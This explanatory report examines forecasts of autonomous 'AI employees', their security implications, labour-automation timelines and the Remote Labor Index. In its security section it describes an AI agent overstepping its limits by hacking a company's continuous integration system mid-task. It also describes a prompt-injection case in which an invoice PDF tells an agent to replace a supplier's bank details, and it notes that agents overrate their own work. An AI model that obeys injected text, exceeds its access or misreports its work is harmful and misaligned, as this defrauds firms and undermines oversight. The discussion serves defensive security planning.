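# Fully autonomous AI employees: when they might arrive and what they change for company security

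## What is meant by a fully autonomous AI employee

In April 2025 Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, forecast in an interview with Axios that AI "virtual employees" would begin to appear on company networks within a year (*Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away*, 22 April). Clinton said each would have its own role in the company, its own "memories" and its own corporate accounts and passwords. It would also have far more autonomy than the AI agents of the time, which typically handled one specific, programmable task, such as responding to alerts about fraudulent emails.

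The forecast was more modest than its headline. It was about when such workers would begin to appear, and a handful at a few companies would arguably have fulfilled it. Clinton gave no number, and nothing Axios reported him saying implied that a virtual employee would do a whole job as well as a person. The word "fully" appears only in the headline. Axios' *AI+* (2025), a newsletter from the same day, carried the story under a heading about "non-human" identities. About two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic to rapidly expand communications team* (2025) paraphrased Clinton as expecting virtual employees to be "more common" within the year, which suggests that some already existed. A year later, Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) used "fully autonomous employees" in its headline and called the forecast "dead wrong", but whether it was wrong depends a good deal on which wording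 is judged.

### Assistants, agents and employees

An AI assistant, such as a chatbot, answers a person's request and then waits for the next one. An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools to pursue a goal. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. The software around the model, called a scaffold, supplies the tools, memory and working environment. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), a study of how such loops react to disturbances, points out that many products are a model plus a scaffold. The same model can therefore be an assistant in one product and an agent in another.

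An AI employee is an agent with a place in the organisation. Nolan (2025), in *AI employees with ‘memories’ and company passwords are a year away*, contrasted specialised tools for single jobs with systems that have "broader responsibilities" and make decisions independently. That distinction is too loose to classify a real product, but Clinton's interview provides the basis for five more definite tests. He described three of them directly, which are the role, the memory and the accounts. The test of long undirected work comes from his example of an agent that had been running for a couple of weeks, and the test of an assigned person comes from his question about who would answer for such an agent.

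| Test | Assistant | Agent | AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing role | None | One task or process | A position with duties that change |
| Persistent memory | At most some facts about the user | Notes on the work in hand | Experience of the firm, carried from one piece of work to the next |
| Own credentials | None | Often a person's access, on loan | Its own accounts |
| Work without direction | One reply | Until the task ends | Days or weeks |
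| A person who answers for it | The user | Whoever started the task | A named manager or owner |

In the third test, a credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who or what is acting. Real products rarely fit neatly into one column, and an agent that processes a firm's supplier invoices is one example.

### An agent for supplier invoices

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes such an agent for Business Central, the company's accounting and business-management software. A supplier or staff member emails a PDF invoice to a mailbox that the agent monitors. The agent imports the file, and a human supervisor reviews the email. Text-recognition software extracts the details, and the agent looks for a matching supplier record. If it cannot identify the supplier with confidence, it asks the supervisor, who may tell it to create a new record. It then proposes how to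 enter the invoice in the accounts and attaches its reasoning to the fields that need review. After the supervisor confirms or corrects the draft, the agent turns it into a purchase invoice ready for approval and posting.

This agent has a continuing but narrow role. It handles the same kind of document from the same mailbox, up to 500 invoices a day. For memory, it relies mostly on the company's ordinary accounting records. It consults a supplier's past invoices, but the software opens a separate task for each document. Its credentials are closer to an employee's, at least inside Business Central, where it moves through the pages as a human user would, under permissions that an administrator assigns.

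Microsoft's Payables Agent fails the test of undirected work. It runs in the background indefinitely, but each piece of work covers one invoice and stops for a person. These human steps are compulsory in the preview version, though Microsoft intends to make some of them optional later. They also allow the agent to pass the last test easily, because a supervisor who has looked at every draft can fairly answer for the result. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* nevertheless calls the product "autonomous", so the word alone does not reliably indicate how much a system does unaided.

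To make the Payables Agent an AI employee, a firm would have to put it in charge of accounts payable. The agent would keep a record that one supplier always bills freight separately. It would email the warehouse from its own address to ask whether a delivery arrived, follow up on a missing order number for three weeks, and decide which invoices to pay first when cash is short. A named finance manager would be responsible for all this work without having seen most of it. The requirement of an assigned person is trivial to meet for the Payables Agent as it stands, but becomes hard to meet in substance once the agent can work alone.

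### Doing tasks and holding a job

A task is one bounded piece of work, such as entering an invoice. A job is a changing bundle of tasks, together with the coordination, judgement and responsibility that join them. O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, covers accounts payable clerks in its entry *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. The core tasks listed there include matching order forms with invoices and reconciling or reporting discrepancies. Microsoft lists purchase order matching, approval flows and anomaly detection among the features that the Payables Agent does not support, so the agent does not do some of the listed tasks or any of the coordination, judgement and responsibility that join them.

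These clerks also do considerable work around their listed tasks. In O*NET's survey, 86% had telephone conversations every day and 66% described their contact with other people as constant. About 60% made decisions every day that affected other people, the organisation's money or its reputation, and 19% faced conflict daily. These figures cover a whole occupation and describe how people do the work now. An agent might replace many of the calls with emails. Still, a clerk who cannot reconcile an invoice usually needs information from someone else, and getting it is part of the job even though it hardly appears in the task list.

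Economists explain the bundling of tasks into jobs by a trade-off. A broad job requires a worker with many skills, while narrow jobs create hand-offs that somebody has to coordinate. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models this trade-off with a firm that has a sequence of *n* tasks and chooses where one job ends and the next begins. Each of the *n* − 1 joins between neighbouring tasks either stays inside a job or becomes a hand-off, so there are 2^(*n* − 1) possible designs. For example, there are four ways to divide the work of reading an invoice, matching it to an order, and settling any difference with the supplier. One person can do all three steps, three people can do one each, or two people can divide them after the first or second step.

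AI changes both the skill and time that jobs require and the coordination needed between them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* assumes that when AI takes over consecutive steps, the worker needs only the skill to verify the final result. For many steps, checking also takes less time than doing, so broad jobs become cheaper to staff. Whether the remaining human jobs get broader depends on how much skill and time AI removes compared with the coordination it leaves behind.

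Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, focus on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of a job. In their model, AI can either help a human with one task or do that task alone while a human does the rest. If the bundle is weak, meaning the task can be separated at little cost, the AI takes it over and the human's job narrows, whereas in a strong bundle the AI improves the work but the human stays. A payables desk plausibly has both kinds of task. Data entry is easy to separate, but a dispute with a supplier is hard to hand to someone who doesn't know the order or how the invoice was recorded.

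The theory has some historical support. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (2025), an article on the economist Tim Harford's website, describes Autor and Thompson's finding about accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over similar routine tasks in both occupations, such as simple arithmetic and spotting discrepancies, but wages rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks because losing those tasks changed the remaining work differently in each job. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of attempts to rate occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do, therefore warns that scores which treat tasks as independent will misidentify which jobs are at risk.

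How current AI redraws jobs in practice remains unsettled, and *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes direct evidence from real projects as limited. The theory gives reasons to expect AI employees both later and sooner. An AI that performs most of a clerk's tasks may still be unable to hold the clerk's job, but a firm can move the telephone calls and disputes to one person and leave a position that an agent can fill, which need not match any job that a human holds today.

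### Why access comes before competence

A single task can require much of the access needed for the whole job. To draft one invoice, an agent needs the mailbox, the supplier records and the ledger, which are a large part of what a payables clerk can access. A firm therefore has reason to grant this access once the agent is useful for some of the work, while people do the rest. An administrator decides whether to grant it and doesn't have to test the agent's ability first.

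Lattice, an HR software company, tried to formalise the arrangement nine months before Clinton's interview. Its chief executive, Franklin, announced in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way* on 9 July 2024 that Lattice would give "digital workers" official employee records. Customers would onboard and train them, set them goals, give them suitable access to systems, assign them a manager and include them on the organisation chart. Three days later, Lattice added a note to the post saying it would "not further pursue digital workers in the product". Raconteur's *Lattice CEO on ‘digital worker’ misunderstanding* described the online criticism as almost universal. In HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout* (2024), Franklin said critics thought she was equating software with people, when the intent was to put a human "directly in charge and accountable"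 for each AI tool.

The objections were about what it means to call software an employee, and they did not stop the underlying practice. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) told administrators about "agentic users", AI agents with an identity in the company directory, an email address, a Teams chat account and a place in the organisation chart. Microsoft also described them as learning from their interactions over time, which would give them something like the memory in Clinton's forecast.

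The documentation for Entra, the Microsoft service that manages such identities, suggests that giving an agent an account is easy. Microsoft offers a special account type for, among other uses, "long-term digital employees" that need mailboxes, chat access and a listing in personnel systems. The account works as soon as it is created, and Microsoft says its mailbox is usually ready in 10 to 15 minutes. These accounts cannot have passwords, so Clinton's forecast was wrong on that detail. The agent instead presents a token issued to a parent identity. Administrators cannot give the account a privileged administrative role.

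An AI employee may also gain access that nobody intended to give it. Many companies let software assign accounts to groups by rule, and each group carries permissions. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) tested a plain rule for "all member users" on a real agent account and found that the rule included the account unless the administrator added a condition to exclude agents.

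A firm can give an agent a role, an account and a responsible manager through settings and paperwork, buy memory as a feature, and let the agent run for weeks even if it works poorly. There are therefore two dates to forecast: when AI can do a whole job competently, and when firms give it the access the job needs. Security risk begins when an agent gets access, because an agent that often makes mistakes can still alter whatever its account can reach.

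### The questions Clinton left open

Clinton told Axios that "there are so many problems that we haven't solved yet" in security. He named how to protect the AI employee's accounts, what network access it should have, and who is responsible for its actions. All three fall under what security staff call insider risk, the risk that someone or something with legitimate access causes harm through malice, error or manipulation.

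Protecting the account means more than keeping its credentials secret. Attackers already buy reused employee passwords, as Axios noted, and an account without a password avoids that risk. But an attacker can also manipulate the agent without stealing its credentials. Prompt injection is text placed in an email, file or web page that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, an invoice agent has to read PDFs from outsiders, and a fraudulent one might contain an instruction to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. Microsoft recommends that firms not give suppliers the address of the monitored mailbox, so that employees see each invoice first and can look for fraud. The software also blocks any supplier record the agent creates until a person releases it, which firms often do only after telephoning the supplier's finance department. Both precautions rely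 on people and take more staff time as the agent's workload grows.

Access for an agent's account is easier to set for a task than for a job. An agent that drafts invoices needs the ledger, but one that runs the payables desk may also need contracts, delivery records and the payment system, and nobody can list in advance everything it will need to resolve an unusual dispute. Axios reported that network administrators were already struggling to monitor which accounts had access to which systems.

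Clinton gave the example of an agent that, without any outside attacker, hacks the company's continuous integration system, where software merges and tests new code before release, while completing a task. He said this would be "a punishable offense" for a human employee, but it was unclear who would be responsible for an agent that had run for a couple of weeks "and got to that point". Those responsible could include the manager who assigned the work, the administrator who granted the access, the supplier of the scaffold and the developer of the model. Microsoft's licensing terms for Agent 365, its product for managing agents, refer to their "owners, sponsors, and managers", so a company can at least attach a name to each agent. It is harder to establish whether the named person could have foreseen or prevented what the agent did in its second week.

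Clinton wanted investment in tools that show what an AI employee's account is doing, and in a new way of classifying accounts that covers such workers. Standards bodies were still gathering views on these matters the following year. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) asked the public how firms should identify, authorise and audit AI agents and limit prompt injection. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps, reports more than 600 formal responses. The session is on 10 November 2026, more than eighteen months after Clinton's interview.

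## What company leaders, experts and forecasting groups predict

Published forecasts of when AI will be able to do human work range from 2027 to the end of the century. This is partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but much of the range is due to their predicting different events, sometimes under the same name. Nearly all of the forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, whereas Clinton's was mainly about what it would have access to.

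### The main forecasts

On 6 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might start to enter the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) quoted the sentence but dropped its hedge in the opening, which said that agents "will" join the workforce by 2025.

OpenAI has since set a more specific goal of having an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Because this is a target, it is evidence of OpenAI's plans as much as its expectations.

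Staff at AI companies tend to expect rapid change in their own work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of Anthropic staff and US adults. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now, while only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. The two groups do different jobs, and the staff already report saving more time with AI. Among staff, 59% said a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

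The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the automated coder. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds that this would happen by late 2029. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date to mid-2028.

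On 10 November the group moved its forecasts earlier again, this time for a more demanding milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

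Broader panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May round, in which the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

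AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and also asks about physical work. It published its latest results in September 2026, based on answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives median forecasts of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

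Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers evaluate AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They project that, if recent trends continue, AI will complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. This is one of the nearer dates, but the standard of quality is low because "minimally sufficient" work counts as success.

| Forecaster | Stated | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
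|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, quoted by NDTV | January 2025 | First agents join the workforce and materially change companies' output | "May" happen in 2025 | None |
| OpenAI, reported by The Indian Express | Reported November 2026 | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | By March 2028 | None given; a company target |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Progress as fast as technically feasible, made explicit in August |
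| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Anthropic staff, surveyed by Sacher and colleagues | Published October 2026 | AI can do at least 80% of the respondent's current work | Over half expect it by 2030 | None |
| Mertens and colleagues | July 2026 | AI completes most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality | 88–97% success by 2030 | Recent trends persist |
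| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | It happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 | None reported |
| AI researchers, reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 | None reported |

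The panel's 2050 date depends on a condition that the panel gave an 80% chance of being met. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions, but it suggests that the unconditional chance reaches 50% some years after 2050.

Economists have tended to forecast how much work AI will do rather than when it will pass a milestone. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled three paths to 2030, without claiming that any of them is likely. In the most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. When the researchers surveyed US adults, the median answers matched the middle scenario, in which cognitive employment falls by 4% by 2030.

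In another survey, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters how likely such scenarios were. 24tv.ua's *Переобулись*, a Ukrainian news report, puts their estimates at 47% for moderate progress by 2030, with AI doing complex projects under human supervision, and 14% for rapid progress, with AI performing as well as the chief executive of a large corporation.

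### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The AI Impacts survey is the best available measure of how much wording affects forecasts, because researchers from the same pool answered two similar questions. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what is feasible, not when firms would replace workers.

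The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, and AI Impacts describes it as probably the largest ever of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, 69 years later. In the round published in September 2026, the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation as well. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and question formats may contribute. Perhaps "every task" brings to mind a list of separate problems, while "every occupation" makes people think of the whole job of a surgeon or a plumber. If so, the later date partly reflects the difference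 between doing tasks and holding a job. But the respondents may not have thought either question through, and we cannot tell from the medians which explanation is right.

Differences in the question asked could account for much of the disagreement in the table. The table's dates for future milestones range from 2027 to 2098, a span of 71 years, and changing the question moved the median by 56 years within a single survey. The date for every task moved by only five years between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

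Survey answers also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asks either how likely a milestone is by a given year (the "fixed-years framing") or in which year it will reach a given probability (the "fixed-probabilities framing"). The answers should be consistent, but people do not have a complete set of probabilities in mind and have to construct one when asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that alternative framings in expert surveys produce substantially different results.

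AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that news reports cite the forecast for tasks, which gives the earlier date, far more often than the one for occupations. It combines the two into a single estimate to make selective quotation harder. Definitions vary even in specialist work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower standard than AI Impacts set.

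The other milestones in the table differ in breadth, quality and cost. The automated coder milestone covers one occupation at a few unusual companies. It compares AI alone with people alone, so a company could reach it and still employ engineers because engineers and AI do better together than either does alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must perform at the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but it may fail on up to a tenth of the useful tasks in each and cost up to five times as much as a person. A system could therefore meet that definition while being too expensive to meet AI Impacts' and still needing someone to handle the tasks it cannot do.

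Some researchers think AGI, defined more loosely, has already arrived. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The exact percentages are unreliable because the sample is small and an online poll may attract people with strong views. The looser definition probably explains much of the difference between these answers and those of a panel whose median forecast is 2050.

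None of these events is the arrival of an AI employee. An agent that runs a payables desk would need to be competent only in that role, not in surgery, plumbing or AI research. Most of the forecasts with late dates therefore set a higher bar than the first AI employees would have to meet. But the agent would also have to track disputes and deadlines for weeks, and the success rates that Mertens and colleagues project for separate tasks do not show that it could.

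### How a date for the automated coder is calculated

The AI Futures Project's automated-coder forecasts are the easiest to examine because the group publishes its reasoning. In August it set out a simple method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no gain. The group assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals until AI alone would be worth more to the company than its engineers.

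Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The gain (the uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they would take about 21 months from August 2026, until about May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure for uplift, which nobody knows well. METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study. It thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. If the true uplift was 1.2, the same formula gives spring 2029. With the staff's figure and a doubling time of three and a half months, which the group derived from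 the staff surveys, it gives mid-2027.

The AI Futures Project also extrapolates from AI companies' revenue and from METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each forecaster chose the inputs to all three methods, and the group acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

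These dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group clarified this only in August, and before then it had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for a slowdown. The assumption may well be wrong, since Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

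METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation, prompted the group's latest revision. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

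Even people who accept METR's findings draw different conclusions from them. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Zvi Mowshowitz relays in his newsletter thezvi, has AI leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

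In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the forecasts on different grounds. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing real work tasks that are much shorter than the AI Futures Project's scenarios and extrapolations of METR's results imply, and that the gap is widening. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released comparable detail. His criticism and METR's finding could both be right if progress is speeding up on well-specified tasks but lagging on messier work.

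### What each kind of forecaster can know

Company leaders and staff have information that others lack. METR's investigation covered several unreleased Anthropic models, and thezvi notes that including them raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. But outsiders cannot fully check the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

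People in these companies also have a commercial interest in AI's success, and their estimates of their own productivity are hard to interpret. METR found that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, while the company's overall progress had roughly doubled. These figures can differ because faster individual work does not speed up everything a laboratory does. METR was also told that AI contributed mainly as an assistant and had done little fully autonomous research so far. Staff can therefore report large gains from AI that still needs a good deal of human direction.

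*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the same divide in interviews with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff may have better information, or people who already expect such growth may be more likely to work there.

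Academic surveys reach many more people, though they miss some of the best informed. For its latest survey, AI Impacts invited authors from six leading publication venues, had a 10% response rate and analysed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio, staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at these venues. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published the results, which its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed as "coming soon" in October 2025.

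In AI Impacts' surveys, the median forecast for AI that can do every task was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in the 2024 round, so the expected wait shrank by more than the time that passed between the two surveys. This does not fit well with the familiar complaint that such surveys always place human-level AI about 20 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research that found, from limited data, that forecasters placed it 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked.

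Forecasting panels and platforms need a rule for deciding whether an event has happened. Platforms such as Metaculus, where members of the public forecast questions with set dates, use written resolution criteria, and a forecast may depend on a detail of those criteria. For some questions, the Forecasting Research Institute instead uses the panel's own later judgement. This avoids having to specify every test for AGI, but it means forecasters must predict what other experts will say.

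The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report that had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, according to a commenter in a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say that a rapid scenario best matched events. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could give the same answer if they expected about a quarter of the panel to disagree.

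### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check the forecasts for 2042 or 2050 yet. Forecasters' track record so far covers only short-range predictions, mostly about software benchmarks, some of which overestimated progress and some of which underestimated it.

The year Altman named has passed, but his prediction is hard to judge because he said only that agents "may" join the workforce and did not define a material change in companies' output. A few agents in useful roles would be enough to fulfill the first part of the prediction. Judging the second part would require evidence from company results.

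More precise forecasts of fast progress have missed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant models completing eight-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate by August. He judged that progress was instead perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project distrusted the group's earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a milestone somewhat stronger than the automated coder, and set his own median at 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to right.

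The larger forecasting errors in 2026 were underestimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, and the median superforecaster said 3.5 hours. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the increase predicted by the end of the year had occurred in less than three weeks.

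Specialists made the same kind of mistake. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest task a model could complete with a 50% success rate would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) said in March that this already felt much too conservative, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though that estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Greenblatt, who had found progress in 2025 slower than the fastest case he considered plausible, then expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

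The AI Futures Project has also revised its view of its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which describes very fast progress towards AI that automates AI research. In August the group judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and it counted a predicted consolidation of Chinese AI projects as a miss. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings do not directly conflict, because the August figure combined many measures and the November figure used one. The group published the November update quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. The group's forecast for 2027 also depends heavily on METR's estimate for a single company.

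## Tests on paid freelance and office work

Most of the forecasts that can be checked so far were about software tests. Since 2025, several research groups have tested AI agents on a wider range of paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, the highest score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Progress has been fast, but the latest figure comes from the model's developer, and the test covers only work that a client can hand over all at once.

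### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, or at Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers. Most of the projects came from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The researchers found others elsewhere online and commissioned a few.

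Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work, and what the professional delivered. The professionals also reported their time and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while some very large projects raised the means to 28.9 hours and $633.

An agent receives the brief, the project files and a list of file formats the judges can open. It works alone and submits a finished set of files. Three human judges independently compare these with the professional's work. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work, and the majority verdict stands. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass, with no extra credit for work that is better than the professional's.

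In the first round of tests, judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, with a limit of 20. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because almost all of the AI's work at that stage was bad enough to reject, and judges who rejected everything would have agreed every time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved. Flaws in good work are also harder to find in 11 minutes, so high scores may be less reliable than low ones.

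The test could not accommodate some kinds of work, so the researchers excluded work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, and work in a team, such as project management. They also excluded physical work, work whose results take time to appear, and work that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser. These rules would exclude the job of a payables clerk who phones suppliers all day. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and includes a lot of design, architecture, 3D modelling, video and audio.

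### Why scores rose up to July 2026

The best agent in October 2025 was Manus, a commercial product. It succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%, and these were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 out of $143,991 for the whole set. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI agents' submissions and missing parts in 35.7%. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

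| Model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | Manus's own product |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 | Codex CLI with a critic, up to $50 a project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 | Claude Code with a critic, up to $50 a project |
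| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code with a critic, up to $150 a project |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | Not stated, except "high effort" |

The project counts follow from the percentages. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that judges could evaluate before the US government restricted access to the model.

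Some of the rise up to July may be due to better test conditions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a critique published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the first agents had one hour for each project and little relevant software. The researchers who ran the test extended the time limit and added software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, but it still completed only about 4% of projects, so these changes alone were not enough to produce a large improvement.

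The July setup was much more extensive, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The models ran in Claude Code and Codex CLI, scaffolds that software developers already use, with an added tool for operating a screen, mouse and keyboard. They had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project, and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. The spending limit was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The earlier limit was $30, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

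The new setup also had a second AI agent criticise the first one's work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief, and the first agent revises its work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. It found that the critic improved results, but it gave no scores without the critic and none for older models in the new setup, so we cannot tell how much of the rise since February came from the models. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairer because both ran in Claude Code with a critic. The larger budget was mainly meant to cover Fable 5's higher prices, so most of the difference between 20 projects and 38 is probably due to the model.

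Mazeika and colleagues also measure how much money AI could save on the whole set of projects, which they call "autoflation". For each project, they take the professional's price, cost(*H*), or the cost of the cheapest AI agent that completed it, cost(*AI*), whichever is lower:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(cost(*H*), cost(*AI*)) / Σ cost(*H*)

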